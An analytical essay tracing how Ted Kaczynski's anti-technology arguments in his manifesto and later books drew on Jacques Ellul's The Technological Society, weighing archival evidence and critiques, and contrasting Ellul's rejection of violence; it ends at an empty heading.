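# Ted Kaczynski's Debt to Jacques Ellul

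## Ellul's thesis and the record of Kaczynski's reading

Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician and bomber known as the Unabomber, based much of his case against modern technology on the work of Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist. His main source was Ellul's book *The Technological Society*, which argues that the search for efficient methods has come to govern every part of modern life and is no longer guided by human purposes. Kaczynski knew the book by the early 1970s, several years before his first bomb, and drew on it heavily in the 1995 essay that made his views public.

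Ellul (1912–1994) spent most of his career at the University of Bordeaux, where he taught the history of law and institutions, and wrote both theology and sociology. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, honoured him for helping to save French Jews, as Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) notes. *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. Kaczynski (1942–2023) earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan, left academia in 1969 and moved to a cabin in the Montana woods. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23 others. In September 1995 The Washington Post and The New York Times jointly published his essay of about 35,000 words, "Industrial Society and Its Future", usually called the manifesto. His brother David recognised him as the author, and the FBI arrested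 Kaczynski in April 1996. He spent the rest of his life in federal prisons, where he continued to write against technology.

### Technique

Ellul's subject was broader than machinery. The blog Technoccult quotes his definition from a post by the technology writer Doug Hill: technique is the "totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. A qualification in brackets limits the efficiency to "a given stage of development", so the word covers the best method available at the time, not a perfect one. Assembly lines, filing systems, advertising campaigns and athletes' training schedules are all technique in this sense. Machines matter to Ellul because they show most clearly where the other methods are heading.

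Ellul gave technique a number of characteristics, and Kaczynski's argument depends on four of them. One is automatism, the automatic choice of the most efficient method. Ellul argued that once people can measure the results of two methods, they no longer really choose between them, any more than they choose whether four is greater than three. His medical example is an operation that surgeons could not formerly perform and now can, which becomes part of surgery without anyone deciding that it should. The argument works best where everyone accepts a single measure of success. Where cost, speed and safety rank the methods differently, somebody still has to decide which matters most, and that decision is unlike comparing four with three.

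Ellul also held that technique grows by itself, which he called self-augmentation. Thousands of people in every trade make small improvements, each of which opens the way to others, so the whole advances without anyone needing to direct it. He put this into two laws. Technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible, and it tends to be geometric rather than arithmetic. The internal combustion engine illustrates the second law. It made the car and the submarine possible, and each of those required further techniques. Because a discovery in one field can be used in several, the possible combinations multiply faster than the discoveries do. Ellul offered this as a tendency and did not fit it to measurements.

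Ellul argued that the good and bad uses of a technique come together, and that nobody can keep one while discarding the other. He therefore rejected the common assumption that a technique is neutral and that its users make it good or bad. He took the police as an example. Everyone wants them to catch criminals, and better methods of detection help them do it. But the police cannot know in advance who the criminals will be, so to catch them reliably they have to watch everybody, including the innocent. This happens even if no official intends any harm.

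The last of the four, autonomy, is the thesis that technique develops by its own logic rather than being directed by human purposes, politics or morals. Ellul found a small-scale model of this in the work of Frederick W. Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory work to find the quickest way to do each task. Taylor treated the plant as a closed organism and an end in itself. What the factory made, and whether anyone ought to make it, were outside the problem he had set himself. Ellul extended the point to society at large. He thought economic life, the state and moral opinion were all adapting to technique, and that none of them steered it. If Ellul was right, electing better leaders or teaching engineers better values would change little, which is the consequence Kaczynski took furthest.

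### The evidence that Kaczynski read him

Resemblance alone would not establish a debt, since many writers of the period complained of machines and bureaucracy, but in this case there are documents. The Labadie Collection, an archive at the University of Michigan, holds Kaczynski's prison correspondence and copies of much that the FBI took from his cabin, including journals, notes, drafts and unpublished essays. In *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2021), the political theorist Sean Fleming asked where the manifesto's ideas came from. Encyc's wiki page *Theodore John Kaczynski* lists the archival items from that article's footnotes with their box numbers. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Fleming used the Labadie papers to ask whether Kaczynski belongs among environmentalists.

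The best evidence is the essay "Progress versus Liberty", in Box 65 of the collection, where Kaczynski refers to *The Technological Society*. Fleming dates the essay to 1972, while other accounts give 1971. Some of the confusion may come from a similar title, since Encyc gives 1971 for "Progress Versus Wilderness", a separate essay that Fleming dates to 1979. Either date puts "Progress versus Liberty" some six years before the first bomb and more than two decades before the manifesto, when Kaczynski had no public and no reputation to protect. Alston Chase, his biographer, found many of the manifesto's core ideas already in it. The essay therefore documents, without relying on Kaczynski's memory, that he knew of Ellul's book when the later argument was first taking shape.

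The collection also contains a letter from Kaczynski to Ellul, in which he disputes part of what Ellul had written. The letter is nearly as good evidence as the essay that Kaczynski read Ellul, and it shows that he read him critically. Some retellings turn this letter into a correspondence. Mosaic quotes the commentator Stephen Hayward, who writes that Kaczynski "had even corresponded with Jacques Ellul"; Hayward also dates *The Technological Society* to 1965, which matches neither the French nor the English edition. No reply from Ellul is known. The letters in Encyc's list are exchanges with others, such as the anarchist John Zerzan and the writer Derrick Jensen. Most of the collection's correspondence dates from after Kaczynski's arrest in 1996, two years after Ellul's death, so any reply would have to be among the older papers.

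The published manifesto does not mention Ellul by name. But Kaczynski kept a second set of footnotes, numbered in Roman numerals, which he described as "private" and left out of the manuscript he sent to The New York Times. They are in Box 64, under the FBI's number K1813, and date from 1995 or 1996. Fleming used them in his 2021 article to trace the manifesto's sources. They are valuable because Kaczynski wrote them around the time of the manifesto and did not mean the public to see them. He may have kept Ellul's name out of the published text because his family knew he admired Ellul and could have recognised him as the author, though this is a guess.

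Kaczynski himself is the main source for how much of Ellul he had read. In July 2001 he wrote comments, now in Box 58, on Scott Corey's article about him, "On the Unabomber". According to Fleming, the comments show that by the time of the manifesto he had read Ellul's books on technology, propaganda and revolution but none of those on anarchism. Kaczynski called himself an anarchist in his letters to the newspapers, but he seems not to have taken the label from Ellul, who is often called a Christian anarchist. He told The New York Times in 1995 that he had needed some label and that this was the only one that seemed to fit.

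David Kaczynski described *The Technological Society* as his brother Ted's "Bible", according to a 2012 post by Doug Hill on The Society Pages. David's account is worth considering because he argued with Ted about philosophers and knew his opinions well enough to recognise them in print. But he was describing Ted's attachment to the book from memory, and writers who attribute the phrase to Ted present David's description as Ted's own admission. The word also suggests a deference that is hard to reconcile with Ted's letter of objection to Ellul.

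The weakest evidence is a remark from 1998, in which Kaczynski supposedly recalled his pleasure at finding that Ellul said what he already thought. None of the dated papers in Encyc's list is from 1998, so the remark has no box number, unlike the essay and the footnotes. Kaczynski, looking back after his arrest, also had some interest in appearing original. An earlier letter gives the remark some support. In February 1969 he wrote to The Wilderness Society, a conservation group, to warn that the growing use of wild land for recreation would bring "more and more scientific control and manipulation" of it. He was therefore worried about control three years before the essay that refers to Ellul. But the English translation of Ellul's book had been in print since 1964, so he could have read it before or after he wrote the letter. The remark may well be true, and if it is, Ellul gave him a theory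 for a conviction he already held.

### What he took from other writers

Fleming calls his method forensic. He combines a "genetic" approach to ideology, which traces where its ideas came from, with a "morphological" approach, which examines how its concepts fit together. He tests both kinds of claims against the papers. Besides the Labadie Collection, he used an archive at Pennsylvania Western University, donated by former FBI agent James Fitzgerald, which became available in 2021.

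Checking what Kaczynski read can overturn a plausible interpretation of the manifesto. The historian Peter Staudenmaier compared it with the work of German right-wing critics of industrial civilisation such as Oswald Spengler and Ludwig Klages. He conceded that he was describing affinities, not influence, and said there was little direct information about what Kaczynski had read. Fleming answers that there is a wealth of such information, covering more than fifty years, with no sign of Spengler or Klages. He concludes that the critique of technology comes mainly from Ellul, a man of the left who counted Marx among his chief influences.

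In the 2021 article, Fleming described the manifesto as a synthesis of Ellul with the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes Fleming's list of the manifesto's main arguments: modern technology forms a single system outside human control, people are badly adapted to living in it, it leads to catastrophe, only revolution can prevent that, and leftist activism is a false rebellion that distracts from the problem. Fleming credits Ellul, in part, with the account of technology, the idea that people are maladapted to it and the attack on leftism. The manifesto's psychology came largely from other sources and rests on three of Kaczynski's distinctive terms.

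The "power process" is Kaczynski's term for what he believed was a universal human need to pursue goals that take real effort and to reach a fair share of them. Fleming traces the idea to two books. In *The Human Zoo* (1969), Morris compared city dwellers to captive animals, which no longer have to work to survive and so look for stimulation. He called this the "Stimulus Struggle". Seligman's *Helplessness* (1975) examined what happens when effort makes no difference. In his experiments, dogs given shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided, which he compared to human depression. Kaczynski's undated notes on Seligman's book are in Box 80, so there is archival evidence for this debt too.

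A "surrogate activity" is one that people take up to have something to strive for when survival no longer takes much effort. Kaczynski counted sport, hobbies, scientific research and political activism among them. The idea closely follows Morris's "survival-substitute activities". "Oversocialization" means a training in society's rules so thorough that a person feels guilty about any thought or feeling that goes against them. Fleming is more tentative about the source of this idea, saying that it "appears to be borrowed" from the French biologist René Dubos.

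These borrowings changed the nature of the complaint. Ellul described a civilisation in which means had displaced ends. Kaczynski added the claim that human beings evolved to struggle for food and shelter, and that a society that removes this struggle makes them ill. Fleming describes Kaczynski's reasons for opposing technology as primarily evolutionary-psychological. A reader could accept either Ellul's whole account of technique or Kaczynski's diagnosis without accepting the other.

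Fleming also lists writers Kaczynski had not read, which suggests that Ellul accounts for a larger share of the influence on the manifesto. Commentators have noticed similarities to Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, and the social critic Paul Goodman, but Kaczynski read neither until after he had sent off the manuscript. There is no evidence that he ever read Freud, Rachel Carson or E. F. Schumacher. He had not heard of Zerzan or the founders of Deep Ecology until after his arrest, and he does not appear to have read Bakunin, Kropotkin or any other major anarchist.

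Part of this list relies on Kaczynski's own statements, and Fleming says in a note that such statements "cannot be taken at face value", since authors may play down their influences or misremember them. He accepts these because nothing in the archive contradicts them. That is reasonable, but the case that Ellul, Morris and Seligman influenced Kaczynski is stronger than the case that other authors did not. A citation in a 1972 essay proves that he knew a book, while the lack of one is much weaker evidence that he did not, because he could have read a book in a library, disliked it and never written about it.

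The story that Kaczynski's cabin held almost nothing to read except *The Technological Society* can be checked against a list of the cabin's contents, made by the Federal Defender's Office and now in Box 29 of the same papers. The archive's annotated copy of Ellul's book does not support the story, because it is a partial photocopy that seems to date from after the arrest. Kaczynski also clearly read more than one book during his Montana years. He wrote in his journal in 1985 about Edward Abbey's novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang*, cited the environmental historian Roderick Nash in an essay, and read the *Earth First! Journal*. His favourite novel was Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*. He may have borrowed some of these works, so they do not establish what was in the cabin in April 1996. Still, Ellul was one of many authors he read, though one he returned to repeatedly.

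## How the manifesto and Anti-Tech Revolution argue that technology cannot be controlled

In paragraphs 114 to 160 of the manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski, writing as FC (1995), argues that nobody can control or reform modern technology. This is the part of the manifesto closest to Ellul. Kaczynski does not name Ellul in it, but he does name the political scientist James Q. Wilson, so he had no general rule against naming people. Evidence of his debt to Ellul therefore has to come from the arguments and, in a few places, the wording.

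### The manifesto's argument in order

In paragraph 121 of the manifesto, Kaczynski took medicine as his example. He argued that medical progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on equipment that only a rich, technologically advancing society can supply, so anyone who wants modern treatment must accept the whole technological system. Ellul reached the same conclusion in *The Technological Society*, under the heading "Monism", though his police example concerns one technique with two effects, while Kaczynski's concerns one field's need for others. Medicine does need those other fields, but Kaczynski gave no reason why a society must also keep technologies that hospitals don't need, such as casino machines.

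In paragraphs 122 to 124, Kaczynski adds an argument from heredity. If doctors found a cure for diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to the disease would survive and have children as often as anyone else, so the genes would spread. Kaczynski thought that only eugenics or genetic engineering could then solve the problem. He argued that a code of medical ethics would not help, because whoever wrote it would be imposing their own values on everybody's genes. The example is weak, since the cure would still work for people who inherited the genes, but it does show a population growing more dependent on medicine.

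Kaczynski then argued that people lose their freedom to technology through repeated compromises. In paragraph 125 he compared this to a strong man who demands part of a weaker neighbour's land, settles for half of what he asked, and later comes back for more, until the neighbour has no land left. In paragraph 127 he used the car as an example.

Before motor vehicles, a person on foot could go where he liked at his own pace, with no traffic rules to obey. The first cars did not reduce that freedom. Nobody had to buy one, and those who did could travel faster and farther. Once cars became numerous, governments had to regulate them, and drivers had to pass tests, get licences, buy insurance and make monthly payments. As cities changed, most people no longer lived within walking distance of their work and shops, so they had to drive or use public transport, which Kaczynski thought gave them even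 less control over their movements. Those who still walked had to keep stopping at lights designed mainly for cars. Although each buyer had chosen freely, their combined choices made it very hard to live without a car.

Kaczynski's example of the car explains well how people can lose an option that nobody decided to abolish, but it does not show that the loss was inevitable. Residents of Amsterdam and Houston can buy the same cars, but those in Amsterdam need them far less, largely because of decisions about streets, railways and building land. The link to Ellul is also weaker here. In Ellul's account of automatism, people adopt a method because it measurably works best. Kaczynski's commuter drives because he can no longer manage in the city without a car, whether or not driving is the best way to travel.

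Paragraph 128 extends the point to electricity, plumbing and the telephone. Each looked like a gain, and Kaczynski said it would have been absurd to resist them. But he argued that together they had shifted control of the decisions that shape a person's life to politicians, executives and remote technicians.

Kaczynski's wording matches Ellul's most closely on the first law of self-augmentation, which holds that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible. In paragraph 129 of the manifesto, Kaczynski wrote that progress "marches in only one direction" within "a given society", and in paragraph 133 that technological advances are permanent "within the context of a given civilization". He knew Ellul's book so well that the shared claim and qualification are unlikely to be a coincidence. Both men needed the qualification because techniques do vanish when civilisations collapse.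 Kaczynski argued that progress is irreversible because people and institutions come to rely on an invention and can give it up only for something more advanced. Supersonic passenger flight is an exception, since it ended in 2003 with nothing faster to replace it, but few people had ever relied on it.

Kaczynski also thought that scientists have a stronger motive than people who resist a technology, because scientists work for a reward while resisters are only trying to prevent something bad. After a victory, he argued, the resisters would relax and the scientists would keep working.

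Kaczynski argued that people must adapt to the technological system. In paragraph 119 he wrote that "technical necessity" guides the system, whatever ideology its rulers profess, and that it meets human needs mainly where doing so helps it to function. He gave the example of skilled workers replaced by machines. Everyone assumes that they must retrain, and nobody asks whether they find it humiliating. Paragraphs 143 to 160 describe how the system makes people adapt. Earlier societies, he argued, could push people only so far before they rebelled, turned to crime or became depressed. Kaczynski believed that propaganda, schooling, mass entertainment, drugs and eventually genetic engineering would remove this limit.

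Kaczynski expected all of this to happen without a tyrant planning it. He acknowledged that a doctor who prescribes an antidepressant does the patient a favour, but argued that the drug also lets the patient tolerate otherwise unbearable conditions, so the conditions remain. In paragraph 156 he extended his argument about cars to treatments for stress. If most people take such a treatment, the pressure on everyone can rise, including those who refuse it. The publisher's jacket for Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964) similarly describes dehumanisation as occurring "not by design but by drift".

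Kaczynski concluded from all this that reform must fail. American society had failed to stop pollution, political corruption or domestic abuse, where the aims are fairly clear, so he doubted that it could reconcile technology with freedom, which means different things to different people. In paragraph 139 he made one exception for environmental problems, which a rational plan might some day settle because solving them, unlike preserving freedom, is in the system's long-term interest.

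| Step in the manifesto | Paragraphs | Nearest passage in Ellul | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good parts of technology come with the bad | 121 | "Monism" | Close |
| Curing inherited disease leads to engineered people | 122–124 | None known | No source |
| Freedom shrinks by small steps, each attractive in itself | 125, 128 | "Self-augmentation": many small improvements that nobody directs | Loose |
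| The car is optional, then required | 127 | "Automatism of Technical Choice" | Loose |
| Progress moves one way within a given society | 129, 133 | First law of self-augmentation | Close, with shared wording |
| Technical necessity guides the system, and people adapt | 119 | Autonomy of technique | Close |
| Propaganda, schooling and entertainment fit people to the system | 147–148, 156 | The chapter "Human Techniques" | Close |
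| Modern life makes people ill by disrupting the power process | 145, 151 | None; the idea comes from Morris and Seligman | No source |
| Reform fails, since even simpler problems defeat society | 136–139 | Autonomy: politics does not steer technique | Loose |

### Rebellion that serves the system

Kaczynski attacked leftism near the start of the manifesto, before any of these steps. He used the word for a psychological type more than a set of opinions, and he traced it to feelings of inferiority and to oversocialization. In paragraph 28 he argued that oversocialized activists rarely challenge society's basic values. They take a principle that society already accepts, such as racial equality or nonviolence, and accuse society of breaking it. He admitted that this account was rough and had exceptions, and he offered no evidence about the motives of actual activists. A movement that appeals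 to an accepted principle can still threaten the existing order. American abolitionists, for example, appealed to the Declaration of Independence and helped to end slavery.

Kaczynski openly acknowledged Ellul in a later essay, *The System's Neatest Trick*. He took its epigraph from page 427 of *The Technological Society*, where Ellul wrote that the society of technical necessity would grant people "the bonus of useless revolt and of an acquiescent smile". Kaczynski argued that technology makes certain social changes necessary. An industrial economy runs better if employers can use everyone's talents and different races can work together peacefully, so old prejudices hinder it. Frustrated people who want to rebel find a ready-made list of causes, including racism, sexism and poverty. By taking up these causes, they help bring about the changes the system needs and draw resentment from conservatives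 that might otherwise have fallen on its institutions. Kaczynski said that nobody had planned the trick. Editors and professors simply favour the causes that people like themselves regard as good for social order.

Kaczynski explained where the trick fails by using a distinction from Ellul's book *Propaganda*, which the essay cites in a footnote. Integration propaganda teaches lasting habits of cooperation and nonviolence, while agitation propaganda stirs up emotion for an immediate purpose such as a war. People who have thoroughly absorbed integration propaganda may oppose the war.

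The epigraph fits the essay less well than it seems to. Society can tolerate Ellul's rebels because they achieve nothing, whereas Kaczynski's rebels change society in ways that serve the System. His version is also hard to test. He declined to define the System, and he conceded that campaigns for black people, women and homosexuals had been real rebellion fifty years earlier. If any cause that wins counts as one the System needed, no successful reform could be evidence against his claim.

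### Why no society can steer itself

*Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2020; first published in 2016) rebuilds the argument with hardly a mention of Ellul. The index lists him only for the first page of the preface. There Kaczynski cites *The Technological Society* and his own manifesto as examples of books that worried people read as "a kind of therapy". Such books comfort them for a while but lead to no action. The first two chapters present the theory, and the other two, "How to Transform a Society: Errors to Avoid" and "Strategic Guidelines for an Anti-Tech Movement", cover strategy.

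In chapter one of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski argues that humans can never rationally control how a society develops. He begins with historical failures. Prohibition in the United States cut drinking per head by sixty or seventy per cent, as its supporters had hoped, but it also gave criminal gangs an enormous trade. Bismarck achieved nearly everything he attempted in Germany, but not the future he wanted for it. These examples cannot prove that such control is never possible, because Kaczynski chose them himself and conceded in a note that exceptions exist.

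He therefore added a theoretical argument. Control requires prediction, and a modern society is too complex to predict. Calculating rational prices for the American economy alone would take, on a cautious estimate, 6 × 10¹³ simultaneous equations. Parts of a society may also be chaotic, which means that tiny errors in the starting data grow until they ruin the forecast. Kaczynski illustrated this with a sequence of numbers. Take a starting value x₀ between 0 and 1 and a constant A, say 3.7, and calculate each number from the one before it:

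xₙ₊₁ = A·xₙ(1 − xₙ)

To predict the nth number, one must know x₀ with an error no greater than 10⁻ᵏⁿ, where k is a constant, so the permitted error shrinks exponentially as the forecast gets longer. When A is 3.7, each extra decimal place of accuracy extends the forecast by only six or seven terms. Kaczynski assumed, without demonstrating it, that a technological society contains chaotic parts that can affect the whole. He added that faster computers would not solve the problem, because they are part of the society they are supposed to predict, and they make that society more complex.

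Kaczynski raised the objection that a government might steer a society by frequent small corrections, as a driver on a rough hillside can steer without being able to predict the whole descent. He replied that a society has no single driver. People disagree about where to go, and he quoted Friedrich Engels's 1890 remark that their conflicting wills produce "something that no one wanted". Leaders also have less power than their titles suggest. President Truman complained that he spent most of his time persuading people to do what they ought to have done anyway. Competition restricts the heads of companies too, since a firm that keeps unskilled workers when machines are cheaper will lose to firms that replace them.

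These points are a strong objection to directing a whole civilisation by a single plan, but a weaker one to modest reform. Kaczynski accepted that economists can influence inflation and unemployment by changing interest rates, because they have plenty of evidence about the short-term effects. Regulating one technology requires only partial control of that kind, with the chance to correct mistakes.

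### Self-propagating systems

Chapter two offers a reason why societies develop as they do. Kaczynski had worked it out some years before the book appeared, since *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011) already contains the opening of the theory in almost the same words. A self-propagating system is one that tends to promote its own survival and spread, either by growing or by producing new systems like itself. Wolf packs, companies, churches and states all qualify, and their members need not intend the result. Kaczynski started from a statement that he called an obvious tautology: the systems best suited to survive and propagate themselves tend to do so better than the others. He then put forward seven propositions, which he called plausible but could not prove:

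1. In a rich enough environment self-propagating systems will arise, and natural selection will give them increasingly subtle ways to survive and spread.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue their immediate advantage with little or no regard for later consequences.
3. Systems that live inside a larger system come to depend on it and on the conditions within it.
4. Transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate.
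5. Some human groups will expand to roughly that limit.
6. Now that both are fast and worldwide, some groups will operate across the whole globe, and this would remain true if machines replaced people.
7. Power will collect in a fairly small number of these global systems.

The argument depends mostly on the second proposition, which Kaczynski illustrated by asking readers to imagine rival kingdoms in a forest. The kingdom that clears the most land grows the most food, supports the largest population and wins its wars. A kingdom that spares trees for future generations loses to one that does not, so reckless kingdoms take over the region. Eventually they all collapse because the forest is gone.

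Kaczynski expected the same thing on a world scale. A few global powers with modern technology would compete for immediate advantage and push the climate, the air and the oceans beyond the range in which complex life evolved. By the third proposition, everything complex depends on that range. He thought that very probably nothing would survive except perhaps some of the simplest organisms, such as certain bacteria and algae. He suggested that this happens to every technological civilisation, which would explain why astronomers have detected no radio signals from other planets.

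Kaczynski also did not think that a single victor or a treaty could keep the peace for long. Without an outside enemy, the victor's own factions would turn on each other, new rivals would keep arising, and a breakdown in one part of such a closely connected world could still spread to the rest. He argued that the cells of an animal's body do not fight each other in this way because evolution had millions of animals to select from over hundreds of millions of years, and one animal's death left the others alive. He expected there to be only dozens or hundreds of global powers, and thought a single failure could wreck the planet for all of them.

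Kaczynski thought intelligent machines would not change the outcome, because the propositions do not depend on human nature. Machines that replaced people would compete under the same pressures. He mocked the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for hoping to ensure that artificial intelligence would be friendly to humans. He wrote that rival groups would develop technology solely to gain advantages over their competitors.

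Kaczynski's explanation is of a different kind from Ellul's. Ellul described traits of technique, and his account of automatic choice leaves open what happens when people disagree about which method is best or refuse to use it. Kaczynski's mechanism doesn't require agreement, because those who refuse a method lose power to those who accept it, and after enough rounds of competition mostly those who accept it are left. He also shifts the subject from methods to the organisations that use them. Selection favours organisations that gain power, which they may do by propaganda as well as by efficiency.

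Kaczynski's forecast also changed. In 1995 he thought the system might survive, and he predicted in paragraph 163 that if it did, it would gain complete control over everything on Earth, including people. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* he predicts that the system will destroy itself. He also drops the exception he had once made for the environment, arguing that powers that would endanger themselves by planning ahead will not repair the climate either.

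### Weak steps in the selection argument

Foresight can help a competitor survive. Companies pay for research that will earn nothing for ten years, and some of them outlast their competitors because of it. In Kaczynski's example of rival kingdoms in a forest, a reckless kingdom loses to its careful neighbour if it exhausts its own land before it has conquered the neighbour. Kaczynski's second proposition therefore needs an extra premise, that recklessness brings an advantage before it does damage, and this will be true of only some technologies.

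The small number of global powers is also a problem for Kaczynski's argument. He argued that natural selection works poorly on a few dozen contenders, and so cannot make them cooperate as cells do. But selection that weak may also fail to eliminate the cautious ones. He could answer that the great powers acquired their habits earlier, in competition among many smaller groups. But habits can change, and states sometimes accept limits. Kaczynski pointed to their failure to abolish nuclear weapons or limit carbon dioxide. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, however, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely did so. The treaty does not refute him, because substitutes were available and states had to give up little, but it does show that the outcome depends on how much they must give up.

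Kaczynski gives the least support for the last step of his argument, that fierce competition would leave the planet nearly lifeless. He wrote that it was "extremely difficult to imagine" any other result, which describes only what he expected.

In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the Norwegian philosopher Ole Martin Moen accepts part of Kaczynski's argument. He agrees that nobody can foresee the effects of major inventions, and that technological progress is an arms race in which groups that hold back fall behind. But he objects to Kaczynski's forecast, which he says allows industrial society only two futures, either extinction or a comfortable captivity like that in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. According to Moen, Kaczynski gives no argument that these are the only possible futures, and by making this forecast he contradicts his own claim that societies cannot predict their development.

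The charge of contradiction is partly fair. Kaczynski had an answer in chapter one, where he allowed vague long-term predictions and thought it safer to predict failure than success. "The system will break down" is that kind of prediction, but the prediction that little more than bacteria will survive is much more specific. The complaint about missing arguments is too strong, since Kaczynski argues in chapter two that extinction will follow, and Moen does not discuss self-propagating systems by name. Moen also treats the two books as one theory, although the idea of captivity comes from the manifesto and Kaczynski predicts ruin in the later chapter.

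Moen's main objection concerns values. In paragraph 69 of the manifesto, Kaczynski says that "primitive man" can accept the risk of disease stoically because it is nobody's fault, while harms from technology are imposed on people. Moen asks why people today could not be stoic as well. He concludes that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology in full and its benefits hardly at all. Moen overstates this in saying that Kaczynski considers only the negative effects, since Kaczynski admits in the manifesto's first paragraph that industry greatly lengthened lives in advanced countries. But Kaczynski never weighs those added years against the losses he describes. A reader could accept every proposition about competition and still want to keep antibiotics and clean water for as long as possible.

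Moen also uses the arms race to argue against Kaczynski's remedy. Unless every country gave up industry at about the same time, those that kept it would gain an advantage over the rest, and a worldwide shutdown would require the kind of coordination that Kaczynski thought impossible.

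## Whether revolution follows from Ellul, and what his readers answered

Moen rejects the collapse of industrial society as a remedy. In *Forward to Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski argued that this remedy follows from Ellul's thesis that technique is autonomous. The foreword opens *Technological Slavery* (2010), a collection of Kaczynski's essays and letters that expanded his earlier collection, *Road to Revolution* (2008).

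Kaczynski granted that people can decide what to do with a particular technology at a given time, but he wrote that nobody controls technology's overall development or its long-term consequences for society. He inferred that people can do little to moderate its effects as long as modern technology exists. He also held that continued technological progress will certainly end in disaster, either a physical catastrophe or the reduction of humanity to a degraded and servile condition, and that only the collapse of technological society can avert this. He thought the collapse would also be a disaster, but a smaller one if it came soon.

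Kaczynski credited Ellul with emphasising autonomy, though not with discovering it. He wrote that the Mexican philosopher Samuel Ramos had stated the principle clearly in 1934, and that the English writer Samuel Butler had foreshadowed it in the 1860s. He called the need for collapse "an obvious consequence" of autonomy, but wrote only that some of Ellul's statements "possibly" imply it. He knew of no conventionally published writer who had said so explicitly, and he attributed their silence to timidity.

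### From autonomy to collapse

Kaczynski could have understood Ellul perfectly and still drawn a bad conclusion from him. If technique is autonomous, nobody steers it. To argue from this for revolution, Kaczynski had to add that unsteered technology will do terrible harm, that a collapse would do less harm, and that people can cause one.

Kevin Kelly, a former executive editor of *Wired*, agrees that technology is autonomous but denies that this is harmful. As Doug Hill pointed out on The Society Pages, Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* describes a "technium" that takes resources for its own expansion and goes beyond human desires. Kelly praised Kaczynski's manifesto as one of the most astute analyses of technology he had read, but he thinks the technium increases human freedom. He may be wrong, but his position is consistent, so technology's autonomy alone doesn't imply disaster.

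Moen argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski's whole case depends on the moral judgement that collapse would be the lesser harm. On Moen's interpretation, Kaczynski thought any bombed-out world better than any technological future, whatever suffering it took to get there. Moen compares this to escaping from a concentration camp, which a prisoner should attempt even at poor odds because everything good is outside. But the political scientist Patrick Chastenet, who heads the French Ellul association, told the journalist Ranc (2020) that Ellul considered people of the twentieth century undeniably happier in material terms than ancient slaves or medieval serfs. Ellul doubted whether they were freer inwardly.

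Kaczynski could reasonably argue that people who cannot control technology could still stop it, just as someone who cannot sail a ship can still sink it. But he also needed to know that a collapse now would be less terrible than a later one, which requires a long-range forecast about a society he considered too complex to predict.

### The letter to Ellul

In his letter to Ellul, Kaczynski objected to two passages, from the sections "Aims of Revolution" and "Focus of Revolution". In one, Ellul wrote that the issue was the present structure of society, not technology as such. In the other, he wrote that the revolution must be against the technological society, not against technology. Further on, he indicated that people must "master technology". To Kaczynski, this seemed to mean that people could have advanced technology and still avoid the bad aspects of the technological society. If Ellul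 did mean that, Kaczynski wrote, the idea was "probably incorrect, and very dangerous".

The text is apparently Ellul's *Autopsy of Revolution*, which appeared in French in 1969 and in English in 1971. The section titles fit its subject, and Kaczynski had read Ellul on revolution.

Ellul had argued that the good and bad uses of a technique come together, and Kaczynski was turning that argument against him. A revolution that kept modern police methods, for example, would keep the surveillance as well. Ellul's distinction makes better sense if the technological society is one that always prefers the most efficient method. People who gave up that preference could own many of the same tools and use them less. Ellul accepted in *Autopsy of Revolution* that they would lose some efficiency and part of their standard of living, so he was not promising all the benefits without the harm. But he did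 not work out which techniques a society could keep on those terms. A community can easily decide to use its tractors less, but an electricity grid is of little use unless it runs all the time.

### Ellul on freedom and violence

In his foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. He was describing what would probably happen if nothing intervened, and he named three things that could prove him wrong. A general war might be destructive enough to end technological society. Enough people might recognise the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decide to upset the course of events. Or God might intervene. The first resembles the collapse that Kaczynski wanted, though Ellul did not recommend war. Ellul's mention of it may be one of the statements Kaczynski had in mind when he wrote "possibly".

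His advice in *Perspectives on Our Age* (1981) was more modest. He suggested treating technique as a collection of objects that may or may not be useful, without believing in it for its own sake or fearing it. People who manage this, he wrote, "destroy the basis for the power technique has over humanity". He thought technique ruled people partly because they revered it. Chastenet similarly says that Ellul condemned modern technique to the extent that people had made it sacred.

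Ellul did not object to the word "revolution". At the Liberation in 1944 he belonged to the Movement of National Liberation, whose members hoped to move from resisting the Germans to remaking French society. He later described their plans as a socialism built from the grass roots through federations and cooperatives.

Ellul objected to violence. In *Violence*, published in English in 1969, he argued that it belongs to the realm of necessity. People who start using it cannot easily stop and always look for ways to justify it, and it provokes more violence. A violent revolt against technique would therefore replace one form of compulsion with another. According to Chastenet, Ellul defended non-violence and what he called "non-puissance", an even more demanding refusal of power. He detested terrorism, including that of the OAS, the underground army that fought to keep Algeria French.

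Ellul's hope was religious. Ellul Forum's *How I Discovered Hope* (2020) reprints a 1980 essay in which he explained what he had learned from chapter 8 of Paul's Letter to the Romans. He believed that God frees people from necessity, and that those who receive this freedom must also work for the material, economic and political liberation of others. He put spiritual freedom first because people who gain only the material kind "always end up re-creating the constraints." He wasn't writing about Kaczynski, but the remark applies to the revolution Kaczynski wanted, because a collapse would destroy the machines and leave survivors with the same habits as the people who built them.

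Ellul died in May 1994, sixteen months before the newspapers published the manifesto, so he never had the chance to answer it.

### The replies

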